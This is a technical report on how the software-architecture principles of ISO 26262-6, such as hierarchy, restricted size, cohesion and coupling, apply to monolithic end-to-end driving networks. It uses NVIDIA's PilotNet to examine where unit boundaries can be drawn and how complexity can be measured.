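# Applying the ISO 26262-6 principles of modularity and limited complexity to monolithic neural networks

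## What ISO 26262-6 asks of software structure, and what an end-to-end network is

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety here means only the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Part 6, whose current edition is ISO (2018), covers software. It sets requirements for how carmakers and suppliers specify, design, write and test any software that safety depends on. Under some of these requirements, the software should form a hierarchy of small parts, each with one job and few ties to the others, so that engineers can read the design and check it piece by piece.

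Developers can also build driving software by training a single neural network on recordings of human drivers. The network takes in camera images and outputs steering commands, and nobody designs the steps in between. Such a network has no parts of the kind Part 6 describes, which is a practical problem for developers who want to put it in a car and for assessors who have to judge it.

Part 6 does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has failed. Malfunction and poor performance are fairly easy to tell apart in conventional software, but the distinction is blurry for a neural network. If a network mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road, it is unclear whether it has malfunctioned or just performs poorly. A related standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards caused by poor performance. The structural requirements of Part 6 apply to safety-related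 software in both cases.

### Risk levels, the V model, components and units

The standard requires more rigour where a malfunction could do more harm. Analysts first list hazardous events, each of which pairs a malfunction with a driving situation. They then grade each event on three scales, described in *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE*, a handbook from the tool vendor Ansys. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is the chance that the car is in the driving situation, regardless of how likely the malfunction is. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or other people to avoid the harm.

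A lookup table in Part 3 (Table 4) turns the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (the least demanding) to D (the most). Below A there is "QM", for quality management, which means that ordinary quality processes will do. The table looks fiddly, but it agrees in every cell with a simple sum. Add the three class numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. (A zero on any scale means no ASIL at all.)

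Suppose a steering function could swerve a car into oncoming traffic. The severity is S3, and the exposure is E4 because most cars meet oncoming traffic on most trips. If the analysts think a driver could hardly ever catch the swerve in time, they choose C3, which gives ASIL D, but if they think an attentive driver would normally catch it, they choose C2, which gives ASIL C. The same network can therefore have to meet different requirements in two cars, depending on what the driver of each is expected to do. The safety goal for the hazard inherits this ASIL, as do the requirements that engineers derive from the goal, down to those for the software.

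Part 6 arranges software work in a V. Down the left side, engineers specify the software safety requirements (clause 6), design the architecture (clause 7), then design and implement the individual units (clause 8). Up the right side, they verify the units (clause 9), integrate them and verify the result (clause 10), and test the finished embedded software (clause 11). At each step on the right, they check the work from a step on the left. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, take up an earlier point by Spanfelner and colleagues that the left side of the V only makes sense if engineers can fully specify what each part does, because otherwise they have nothing to verify the next refinement against.

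ISO 26262 divides software into components and units. A software component implements one or more functions that are logically and technically separable from the rest, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, which paraphrases the standard's vocabulary. It can contain smaller components, units, or both. A software unit is the smallest part that engineers can specify and test on its own. Groß, Moore and Lee, in *Planning Software Architecture and Modeling Patterns for ISO 26262 Compliance*, advise putting all of the algorithm into the units and only connections at the levels above, because logic at the higher levels makes it harder for tests to exercise the whole design.

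The Ansys handbook uses automatic emergency braking as an example. It divides the function into a radar tracker and a braking controller, then divides the tracker into three parts, which cluster radar points, predict each tracked object's next position, and estimate its current position. One low-level requirement is roughly that the software must start a new track if a new cluster lies further than a set distance from the predicted position of every existing track. A tester can check this with one cluster just inside the distance and one just outside it. If the test fails, engineers know which part of the software to inspect.

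The same example shows what the standard means by cohesion and coupling. Cohesion is how far the contents of one component serve a single purpose. The tracker is cohesive because everything in it exists to follow objects. Coupling is how far one component depends on the inner workings of another. The braking controller needs only the list of tracks from the tracker, so the two are loosely coupled, and a team could replace the tracker's prediction method without changing the controller. If the controller also used the tracker's intermediate calculations, the two would be tightly coupled, and a seemingly harmless change to the tracker could alter the braking.

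### Table 3: the nine principles

Clause 7.4.3 requires the architectural design to have characteristics including comprehensibility, simplicity, verifiability, modularity, maintainability and encapsulation, which means that a component hides its internals behind its interface. The stated aim is to avoid systematic faults, which are mistakes made during development rather than random hardware failures. Table 3 of Part 6 lists nine principles for achieving these characteristics and rates each one at every ASIL as either recommended ("+") or highly recommended ("++").

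| Entry | Principle | A | B | C | D | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Hierarchical structure | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Components nest inside larger ones, down to units |
| 1b | Restricted size and complexity | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Each component stays small and simple enough to follow |
| 1c | Restricted interfaces | + | + | + | ++ | Little data crosses a component's boundary |
| 1d | Strong cohesion | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | The contents of a component serve one purpose |
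| 1e | Loose coupling | + | ++ | ++ | ++ | Components depend little on each other's internals |
| 1f | Suitable scheduling | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Tasks run in the right order and on time |
| 1g | Restricted interrupts | + | + | + | ++ | Few events may break into a running task |
| 1h | Spatial isolation | + | + | + | ++ | Components cannot overwrite each other's memory |
| 1i | Managed shared resources | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Components do not clash over memory, processors or devices |

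The first five principles concern how designers divide a function into parts, and they are hard to apply to an end-to-end network. The other four (scheduling, interrupts, isolation and shared resources) concern how software runs on a processor. A network runs inside ordinary software on ordinary chips, so engineers can mostly deal with those four in the surrounding program.

ISO 26262-6 highly recommends ("++") all nine principles at ASIL D but only four at ASIL A. Those four include hierarchical structure and restricted component size. Strong cohesion and loose coupling are recommended at ASIL A and become highly recommended at ASIL B.

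The table gives no numbers for what counts as "restricted". A footnote defines the word as minimising size, complexity, interfaces or interrupts in balance with other design considerations, so companies that want a numerical limit have to set their own. Groß and colleagues, who work at the software company MathWorks, cite guidance that it wrote with several automotive firms for software designed as block diagrams. The guidance suggests fewer than 500 elements in a model and a cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of independent paths through the logic) of 30 or lower. They add that these thresholds are often debated, and that one measure alone can mislead, since a single block may hide a lot of branching logic.

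All the entries in Table 3 are alternatives, so a developer need not apply every method listed. Clause 4.3 distinguishes alternative entries, numbered 1a, 1b, 1c, from consecutive entries, numbered 1, 2, 3. For alternative entries, the developer applies an appropriate combination of methods, prefers the higher-rated ones, and gives a rationale for why the combination meets the requirement. The combination may include methods that the table does not list. For consecutive entries, every recommended method applies unless the developer can justify omitting or replacing it. Separately, clause 4.2 allows a developer to depart from a requirement, given a rationale that the non-compliance is acceptable and an evaluation of that rationale under Part 2.

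The wording therefore leaves some room for a network that fails on cohesion, for example. That room is limited, because the characteristics in clause 7.4.3 are requirements however the developer achieves them. A developer who sets aside hierarchy and small components still has to show by other means that the design is comprehensible, modular and verifiable.

Older papers on this subject use slightly different terms because they follow the 2011 edition. Table 3 of that edition listed seven principles, without spatial isolation and shared resources, and used "high cohesion" and "restricted coupling" where the 2018 edition has "strong cohesion" and "loose coupling". The two sets of terms mean the same thing for the purposes of this report.

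### Why structure matters for safety

Salay and colleagues give two reasons why the division into components matters. First, an assessor cannot hold a whole driving system in mind, but can understand a tracker, then a controller, then the connection between them. Second, formal analysis can proceed part by part. If an analyst shows that each part meets its own specification, and that the specifications together imply the safety goal, there is no need to analyse the whole system at once. Three parts with a thousand possible states each have three thousand states to analyse separately, but up to a billion combinations if they must be analysed together.

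A third benefit arises when functions of different importance share a computer. Groß and colleagues give the example of a component that reports non-critical diagnostic data alongside one that can affect braking. With a firm boundary between them, engineers can show freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in the first can spread to the second and violate a safety requirement. They can then reserve the more demanding verification for the braking component and develop the other to a lower standard. Without that boundary, both components have to meet the higher standard.

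A system without components may still be safe, but people have fewer ways to find out whether it is. A developer could in principle make up for that with other evidence, and how far that works is a central question in this subject.

### Where the standards stand

The first edition of Part 6 came out in November 2011, and ISO (2011) lists it as withdrawn since December 2018, when the second edition replaced it. The main changes listed in the second edition's foreword cover topics such as trucks, motorcycles, semiconductors and cyber-security, but not machine learning. ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2018 text in 2024, so it remains current, though its status is now "to be revised".

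That revision is under way. DIN's *ISO/WD 26262-6*, the German standards body's project page, dates the start of work on the new Part 6 to 21 October 2024. In January 2024, UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) projected a release in 2027, with artificial intelligence among the topics for updating. Publication has since slipped to the second quarter of 2028, according to Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update*, a consultancy's post from July 2026. It puts the second draft in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the draft international standard in the fourth quarter of 2027. Part 6 had drawn about 300 comments by the time of the post, more than any other part. The same post lists the validation of machine learning as a gap the committees still need to address, so it would be unwise to count on the third edition to solve the problem.

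ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how to divide an AI system into parts. It supplements ISO 26262 but does not replace Part 6. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

The 2018 edition is the right one for a project that starts now. Its scope clause exempted systems already under development when it was published. If the third edition keeps that exemption, a car whose development began in 2026 could be released under the 2018 edition.

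### PilotNet, a network without designed parts

An end-to-end network is one that developers train as a whole to map sensor data to a driving command or path. A monolithic network has no internal parts that its designers gave their own function, specification and interface. The two properties often occur together, but developers can also build a network from designed modules and train it end to end. PilotNet, a steering network from the chip company NVIDIA, is both end-to-end and monolithic, and it is a convenient example because it is small and well documented.

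PilotNet builds on work dating back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN showed that a neural network could steer a car on public roads. About fifteen years later, the DAVE project trained a network to drive a radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley, where it drove about 20 metres between crashes. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes DAVE-2, which applied the idea to real roads with much more data and computing power. NVIDIA later named the DAVE-2 network PilotNet.

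Three cameras behind the windscreen recorded the road while a person drove, and the car's data network supplied the steering angle. By late March 2016 the team had about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and added artificially shifted and rotated images so that the neural network would learn to recover from a bad position. The target for each altered image was a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. The network outputs one number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero when the car drives straight. Training adjusts all the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between that number and the target.

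The network first normalises the image in a step that training does not change. The result passes through five convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters, or kernels, across its input and produces "feature maps" that record where each filter responded. Next are fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 values, in which every value depends on every value in the previous layer. The last of these layers feeds the single output.

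The layer sizes determine the parameter count. A convolutional layer with $k \times k$ kernels, $m$ input maps and $n$ output maps has $k^2mn$ weights and $n$ biases (one constant per output map). A fully connected layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs has $mn$ weights and $n$ biases. The input is an image of 66 by 200 pixels in three colour planes.

| Layer | Kernel and step | Output | Calculation | Parameters |
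|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 5×5, step 2 | 24 maps, 31×98 | 25·3·24 + 24 | 1,824 |
| Convolution 2 | 5×5, step 2 | 36 maps, 14×47 | 25·24·36 + 36 | 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 5×5, step 2 | 48 maps, 5×22 | 25·36·48 + 48 | 43,248 |
| Convolution 4 | 3×3, step 1 | 64 maps, 3×20 | 9·48·64 + 64 | 27,712 |
| Convolution 5 | 3×3, step 1 | 64 maps, 1×18 | 9·64·64 + 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected 1 | – | 100 values | 1,152·100 + 100 | 115,300 |
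| Fully connected 2 | – | 50 values | 100·50 + 50 | 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | – | 10 values | 50·10 + 10 | 510 |
| Output | – | 1 value | 10·1 + 1 | 11 |

The 1,152 inputs to the first fully connected layer are the 64 maps of 18 values each, laid out in a row. The convolutional layers have 131,348 parameters and the fully connected layers have 120,871, for a total of 252,219, which fits the "250 thousand" that Bojarski and colleagues report. They also report about 27 million connections, which fits the 26.9 million in the layers above if each convolutional weight is counted once for every position where its filter lands.

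The network's designers warn that end-to-end training makes it impossible to cleanly separate the layers that extract features from those that steer, although they loosely thought of the convolutional layers as a perception component and the fully connected layers as a controller. A single error signal, measured at the steering output, is used to adjust all 252,219 parameters together. This does not train the fifth convolutional layer to produce a description of the road that a person or another controller could use.

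Bojarski and colleagues chose an end-to-end network to avoid recognising features that people had picked out, such as lane markings and guard rails, and writing rules on top of them. They argue that a system does better when training optimises every step for the final result, because people choose intermediate goals that are easy to interpret but not necessarily best for driving. This is almost a direct argument against Table 3, which is largely meant to make software easy to interpret. Their paper does not test the argument, because it does not compare the network with a modular system that had the same data.

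The team reports that the network steered about 98% of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, and drove 10 miles of a divided highway with no interventions. In their simulator, they counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving. By that measure, 98% means one intervention every five minutes, which is impressive for 72 hours of data but far from good enough for an unsupervised car.

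Driving models have grown much larger since PilotNet. Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA released openly in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 40,000 times as many as PilotNet. Anything that is hard to review in PilotNet is unlikely to be easier to review in a model of that size.

Salay and colleagues also used PilotNet as their example when they examined how end-to-end learning affects the V model. They argue that the unit level no longer exists, because there are no parts that engineers can develop independently of the architecture. The layers are an architecture of a sort, but they work more like a general-purpose machine that acquires its driving function through training. Researchers may still find parts with distinct functions inside a trained network, but those parts emerged from training, and retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them arbitrarily. Salay and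 colleagues base this argument on how training works and do not measure how much the parts move. They conclude that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use of machine learning and should confine machine learning to individual components of an architecture that people have designed.

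## Deciding what counts as a component and a unit in a neural network

People have to agree on what a component is before they can check whether it is small or cohesive. Table 3 applies to components and clause 8 applies to units, but ISO 26262 was written with conventional software in mind. A developer who uses a neural network therefore has to choose the boundaries and defend them to an assessor. There are at least five places to draw them in PilotNet, and a bad choice can make the later checks meaningless or impossible.

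Engineers can base most of the test on the standard's definitions by checking whether a part of the network is separable from the rest and whether they can specify and test it on its own. They can also check whether they could replace the part without changing anything else, since much of the practical benefit of loose coupling comes from being able to do this.

| Choice | Specify on its own? | Test on its own? | Replace on its own? |
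|---|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Yes, as arithmetic | Yes, against a reference program | Yes |
| Whole trained network | Partly | Yes, with images and driving tests | Yes |
| One layer | Only its arithmetic and array sizes | Only its arithmetic | No, later layers depend on its exact outputs |
| One neuron | Only its arithmetic | Only its arithmetic | No, for the same reason |
| Group of neurons found after training | Only after the fact | Partly, by disturbing it and watching the steering | Not in general |

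### The inference code and Table 6

Inference code is the program that runs a trained network in the car. For PilotNet, it amounts to nested loops that multiply, add and pass results from one layer to the next. This program is an easy choice for the software unit because it is ordinary source code, for which the standard has many requirements.

Table 6 of Part 6 lists ten design principles for units. It was Table 8 in the 2011 edition, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, go through that version as part of a review of every requirement in Part 6. A plain implementation of PilotNet could meet all ten:

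| Entry | Principle | How PilotNet's inference code could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | One entry and one exit point per function | Each layer is a function that returns once, at its end |
| 1b | No dynamic objects or variables, unless the program tests them as it creates them | Array sizes never change (the largest holds 72,912 values), so the program can reserve all its memory at the start |
| 1c | Initialisation of variables | Each sum starts from the bias |
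| 1d | No multiple use of variable names | Each array has its own name |
| 1e | No global variables without a justification | Functions receive weights and inputs as arguments |
| 1f | Limited use of pointers | The code mostly needs arrays with fixed bounds |
| 1g | No implicit type conversions | The code converts pixel values to decimal numbers explicitly |
| 1h | No hidden data flow or control flow | Each layer reads only its own weights and the previous layer's output |
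| 1i | No unconditional jumps | Loops of fixed length are enough |
| 1j | No recursion | The layers run once each, in order |

Production code that relies on a large graphics-processor library may do worse, but that is a familiar engineering problem.

None of this concerns driving. If a team accidentally reversed the sign of every steering angle in the training data, the resulting network would steer left where the road bends right, but its inference code would be identical to that of a correctly trained network and would still meet all ten principles. Code coverage is just as uninformative. The loops have fixed lengths, so a single camera image runs essentially every line, and a tester could then report complete statement coverage.

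The problem is clearest in principle 1h. An engineer can trace every value in the source code from one array to the next. But the weights determine the data flow that matters for safety, which is how much each feature of the road affects the steering.

Salay and Czarnecki distinguish the ten principles from the properties they are meant to achieve, such as simplicity, comprehensibility, robustness and testability. They consider all of these properties relevant to machine learning, but judge that the principles apply poorly to it because they are written for languages like C. They also find no generally accepted design principles for achieving these properties in a trained model. A developer who reports full compliance with Table 6 has therefore followed the wording of the requirement for one program without achieving its purpose for the function that steers the car.

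The inference code should still be a unit, but not the only one. A bug in it could be dangerous, and it is easy to specify as a program that correctly runs any network of a given shape. Engineers can test it by loading known weights and comparing its output with that of a trusted implementation.

### Treating the weights as configuration data

Part 6 of ISO 26262 sets requirements for configurable software, with the detail in Annex C. It distinguishes configuration data, which engineers fix when they build the software, from calibration data, such as an engine's idle speed, which they set after the build. A developer might argue that these requirements already cover numbers that change what a program does, including a network's weights. PilotNet's 252,219 weights and biases resemble calibration data in one respect, since engineers load them into a finished program as a file.

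Under this classification, the weights would inherit the safety level of the software that uses them. The developer would have to put them under version control, tie each version to a version of the code, and protect them against unintended changes. At four bytes per parameter, the file is about one megabyte, so a checksum could detect corruption with little computation.

It would not settle whether the values are right. Annex C calls for a specification of the data's valid values, purpose and known interdependencies. An engineer can write this for an idle speed and can say what raising it by 10% will do. Nobody can state the purpose of one weight among the 115,300 parameters of PilotNet's first fully connected layer, and its effect depends on nearly all the others. A range for each weight is easy to write down but almost no use. If every parameter were zero, each would probably lie within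 its range and the file could have a valid checksum, but the network would output zero for every image and the car would drive straight at every bend.

Calibration normally adjusts a function that somebody has already designed, but PilotNet's function does not exist until its weights are set. Annex C is a reasonable way to manage the weight file, but it cannot replace a unit design.

### The whole trained network

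If the code and the weights only make sense together, the obvious unit is the two combined. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) describe what this involves for a lane-detection network in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*. In their scheme, unit design and implementation (clause 8) end with a frozen model, including its weights. Unit design also produces the annotated dataset, divided into training, validation and test sets. In unit verification (clause 9), engineers test the frozen model on the test set against performance targets fixed in advance.

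They also call for back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the same inputs through the trained model and the version that will run in the car, then compare the outputs. This catches errors in the conversion from, say, a Python training framework to C++ code, so testing the trained model alone is not enough to verify the unit in the vehicle. A guideline for machine-learning components from USCAR, a research body of American carmakers, likewise has separate steps for verifying the model and the target code.

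Writing the specification is harder. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives a good example for a network that finds traffic signs. The network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Detecting the sign in 95% of frames can be enough because the car sees each sign in many frames, and a separate decision component can wait for several detections before it acts. PilotNet has no such component after it. A developer could require its output to stay within some tolerance of a reference command in 95% of frames, but would then have to show how the other 5% affect the car's path, especially if the bad frames come in a row.

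A partial specification can help. Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing down constraints that the correct function must satisfy even if nobody can define the function completely. One kind, an equivariant, says that a certain change to the input must produce a certain change in the output. If $F$ is PilotNet and $m$ mirrors an image left to right, a plausible constraint for simple lane following is

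$$F(m(I)) = -F(I),$$

which means that a mirrored road should produce the opposite steering command. (It is only approximate, since a mirrored American road has traffic on the wrong side.) Engineers can check this on any number of images without knowing the correct steering angle for any of them. However, a network that always drives straight ahead would also pass, so constraints like this one can expose faults but cannot define good steering.

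Salay and Czarnecki also estimate what share of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods still apply to such a component. They give highly recommended methods double weight and average over the four ASILs. If the component has a specification but its implementation can't be interpreted, 97% of testing methods still apply but only 26% of verification methods. If the implementation can be interpreted but there is no specification, 52% of testing methods and 50% of verification methods apply. PilotNet lacks a complete specification and is hard to interpret, so by their scoring at most about half of the testing methods and a quarter of the verification methods could apply to it.

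The whole network is still the best of the five choices. It has a real interface, taking in an image and outputting one number, and a team could swap in a different network without changing anything else. However, neither existing scheme was meant for a unit that performs the whole driving function. Radlak and colleagues explicitly exclude end-to-end learning, and Salay and Czarnecki assume that machine learning implements single components within a human-designed architecture.

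### Layers, neurons and groups of neurons

Layers look like components on a diagram, and their arithmetic is easy to specify, but that specification doesn't describe what a layer contributes to the network's task. The fifth convolutional layer of PilotNet, a steering network, takes 64 maps of 3 by 20 values and produces 64 maps of 1 by 18. The same description would fit a layer of that shape in a network that recognises cats.

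The layer is not separable, as reordering its output shows. If an engineer shuffled the 64 maps that the fifth convolutional layer produces, the layer would still extract the same information, but the steering would almost certainly go wrong because the next layer's weights are matched to the original order. If the engineer then shuffled those weights to match, the network would behave exactly as before. There are $64!$ such orderings, or about $10^{89}$, and nothing in training favors one over another. The meaning of a layer's output is therefore a convention specific to that layer and the next. A replacement that found lane edges equally well would fail unless it happened to follow the same convention.

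The individual neuron is at the opposite extreme from the whole network. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and usually applies a simple function that sets negative results to zero. PilotNet has only 397 distinct sets of weights, since each convolutional filter applies the same weights across the whole image, and each set would meet any reasonable size limit. Testers can also measure activity at this level. An ISO/IEC (2020) technical report on testing AI-based systems includes measures such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. However, neuron coverage describes the tests and does not specify what a neuron should do, so a tester who sees a neuron activate cannot tell whether it should have.

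A group of neurons found after training is a better candidate for a unit than a layer or a single neuron, because researchers may be able to describe its function in terms of something on the road. For example, they might find that some of PilotNet's filters respond together to the edge of the road. They could then switch those filters off and see whether the car drifts.

This description still falls short of a unit specification in two ways. The researchers write it after they have seen the behaviour, so it records what the group seems to do and gives no independent standard for what the group should do. The group also has no enforced boundary. Its neurons may respond to things other than road edges, and any neuron in the next layer can use their outputs for an unrelated purpose. Such a description may be good evidence about a network, but an assessor should not accept it as a unit specification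 without further support.

### Does the unit level exist at all?

Salay and colleagues go further and argue that an end-to-end network has no unit level at all. They reason that one training run produces every part of PilotNet at once, so nobody develops any part independently, and that any groups with distinct functions that emerge are unstable.

The instability comes from training, which searches for weights that make the error small. Many different sets of weights do this about equally well, so the search can end in a different place even with the same data. Two networks may behave alike but be very different inside. Salay and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. The section on cohesion and coupling discusses the empirical question of how much trained networks differ in practice.

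A developer can declare the whole network to be the unit, as above, which formally preserves a unit level. But unit verification and integration then check nearly the same thing, so developers have one fewer chance to catch a mistake in the V model. Salay and colleagues regard a single-component architecture as the pitfall that the modularity principles are meant to prevent, and they note that it can also arise inside a larger design if one network does too much.

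Freezing the weights is a better reply to the point about instability. Once a developer releases a version, its weights stay the same, and so does any group of neurons that researchers have found in it. If they have shown that certain filters respond to road edges in version 1.0, those filters do so in every car that runs it. Instability is therefore not a good reason to reject an analysis of a released network's internal structure. But freezing does not answer the other half of the argument, because a frozen group of neurons still has no prior specification and no enforced interface.

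The instability also recurs with every update, and updates may be frequent. In the lane-keeping example in Radlak and colleagues, cars send unfamiliar road scenes to a server, where engineers add them to the training data and send back a new model. In conventional software, changing a radar tracker's prediction method does not change the braking controller's source code, so much of the evidence about the controller remains valid. Retraining PilotNet, however, can change all 252,219 parameters. The developer then has to retest the whole network and look again for the road-edge group, which may no longer be there.

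Radlak and colleagues suggest testing ten independently trained copies of a network (the number is only illustrative) to see whether training gives reproducible results. Such a test would show whether performance is stable across training runs, but not whether the networks work the same way internally.

A developer can preserve some earlier findings by retraining only part of the network. If the developer keeps PilotNet's convolutional layers fixed and retrains the fully connected ones, 131,348 parameters stay the same and 120,871 may change. Findings about what the convolutional filters respond to would still hold, but findings about how the network uses those responses would not. The new version might drive worse than one retrained in full, so the developer would have to measure the difference.

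### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides an AI system

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), offers a division that fits machine learning better. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains this division and applies it to a battery. The top-level element is the AI system, which contains one or more AI components. An AI component may be a step that prepares data or processes results, or an AI model, which draws inferences from inputs. A trained network, including its weights, is an AI model, which is another reason not to treat the weights as mere configuration data.

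The split determines which standard applies:

| Part | Standard |
|---|---|
| The complete vehicle function (the "item") | ISO 26262 |
| Elements outside the AI system | ISO 26262 |
| AI components that are not AI models, such as conventional pre-processing | ISO 26262 |
| The AI system as a whole | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| AI models | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Functions that depend on complex sensors such as cameras also need ISO 21448. The battery in the case study is a simple example because it does not need this additional standard.

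The function estimates a battery's state of charge, or how full it is. A bad estimate can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. Skoglund and colleagues pair a learned estimator with a simpler monitor that uses no AI. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block a bad estimate before it leads to thermal runaway. Engineers develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and the estimator under ISO/PAS 8800.

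This does not free the model from safety requirements. Skoglund and colleagues stress that it would only if the monitor could handle every way the model might fail, and their monitor handles only some. They took the safety measures that ISO 26262 lists for sensors and assigned each one to the monitor or the estimator. The estimator still had to address several kinds of failure, including readings that stick at a plausible value, constant offsets and oscillation. Dividing the system made clear which part had to deal with each failure, but the model remained opaque.

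The same division would put PilotNet's trained layers into a single AI model. Its fixed normalisation step could be a separate pre-processing component under ISO 26262, as could the code that turns the network's output into a command for the steering motor. The inference code also needs conventional assurance against programming errors. None of these boundaries divides the trained layers. ISO/PAS 8800 has an informative annex, Annex F, on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, which is the place to start for a developer who wants to claim smaller units. The annex gives guidance but sets no requirements, so the developer would still have to show that each proposed unit can be specified and tested on its own. For PilotNet as NVIDIA built it, the most defensible choice is to record the whole trained network as one component with one unit, and apply the checks in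 Table 3 to it.

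## Checking hierarchy, size and complexity

ISO 26262-6 highly recommends hierarchical structure and restricted size at every ASIL, so a developer has to address both even where the risk is low. If PilotNet counts as one component with one unit, the hierarchy check is easy to settle, and PilotNet does poorly. The size check is harder because the result depends almost entirely on what the developer counts.

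### Layers are not a hierarchy of functions

In Table 3, "hierarchy" refers to components that contain other components. In the emergency-braking example, engineers can split a requirement on the tracker into requirements on its parts, and if every part meets its own requirement, the tracker should meet the original one. PilotNet's layers don't form this kind of hierarchy, although they look like one in a diagram, because they are steps in a sequence and none contains another. Nobody knows how to split "keep the car in its lane" into one requirement per layer.

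The layers do form a hierarchy based on how much of the image each value depends on. In the first convolutional layer, each value depends on a patch 5 pixels square. The patch grows to 13, 29 and 45 pixels square in the next three layers, and to 61 in the fifth, almost the full height of the 66-pixel-high image. Later layers can therefore respond to larger things, such as a bend rather than a short piece of lane marking. A reviewer can use these sizes to work out how much of the road could affect a value, but not what the value is for.

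Labelling the convolutional layers "perception" and the fully connected layers "control" would not create a hierarchy of functions either. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) repeats NVIDIA's earlier warning that there is "no hard boundary" between the two. The engineers also chose the convolutional layers by trying different configurations, so the layer boundaries reflect what worked well in experiments, not a division of the driving task.

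Developers can still claim credit for the hierarchy around the network, with its separate pre-processing and output code, as long as they don't imply that the trained layers contain a hierarchy of functions.

A monolithic network might have an advantage in size. Bojarski and colleagues expected end-to-end training to allow smaller networks, because the system can learn to solve the problem in the fewest processing steps. But Salay and colleagues say that in some cases an end-to-end system needs exponentially more training data than one with a programmed architecture. Even if both are right, a network could do well on restricted size and still fail on hierarchy.

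### Lines of code and independent paths

The simplest measure of software size is lines of code, usually without blank lines and comments. The usual measure of complexity is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a function, where a path is independent if it includes at least one step that no path counted so far has used. If a function has $N$ blocks of code and $E$ possible jumps between them, its complexity is

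$$M = E - N + 2.$$

Programmers can calculate cyclomatic complexity by counting the two-way decisions and adding one. Three if-statements in a row give a complexity of 4, although there are $2^3 = 8$ routes through the code. McCabe's usual limit is 10 per function, while the MathWorks guidance for block diagrams allows 30.

PilotNet's inference code passes easily. A plain convolution function needs six nested loops (over output maps, output rows, output columns, input maps, kernel rows and kernel columns) and one decision that sets negative results to zero. That makes seven decisions and a complexity of 8. A fully connected layer needs two loops and the same decision, for a complexity of 4. The main program only calls the layers in order, so its complexity is 1. All of this code might take about a hundred lines.

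All of these numbers would be the same for a network with ten times as many filters in every layer. They would also change for reasons unrelated to driving. For example, the convolution function of a network that pads the edges of an image might need four extra comparisons to check whether the kernel extends past an edge. That would raise the function's complexity to 12, which is over the limit.

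*Analysis and Improvement of Model Architectures for Safety Related Systems* (Doerr and Bachmann, 2018) applies the architectural principles of Part 6 to Simulink block diagrams. It uses metrics but emphasises the principles behind them. The same priority makes sense for neural networks, because a low complexity number is evidence of an understandable design only if the measured code contains the design, and PilotNet's inference code contains very little of it.

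### Counting each ReLU as a branch

A developer could try to fix this by counting branches in the network itself. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. A programmer can write it as an if-statement, so each ReLU looks like a branch. PilotNet has one for every value in its hidden layers:

| Layer | Calculation | ReLUs |
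|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 24·31·98 | 72,912 |
| Convolution 2 | 36·14·47 | 23,688 |
| Convolution 3 | 48·5·22 | 5,280 |
| Convolution 4 | 64·3·20 | 3,840 |
| Convolution 5 | 64·1·18 | 1,152 |
| Fully connected 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Fully connected 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Fully connected 3 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **107,032** |

This assumes that every hidden layer uses ReLU. The text of the original PilotNet paper does not name the activation function, and later versions differ. The student racing car in *Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car* (2019) used a modified PilotNet with a ReLU after each hidden layer. MIT AlphaPilot's *Imitation Learning Lab* and the network of about 265,000 parameters in *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017) use ELU, a related function that follows a curve for negative inputs instead of going flat.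 ELU also treats positive and negative inputs differently, so the number of branches would be the same, but the analysis of linear regions below would not apply.

PilotNet has 107,032 branches, so its cyclomatic complexity is 107,033. Its ReLUs have at most $2^{107{,}032}$ activation patterns (combinations of active and inactive ReLUs), a number with 32,220 digits. Many of these patterns can never occur because the ReLUs share inputs and depend on each other, but nobody can list the ones that can.

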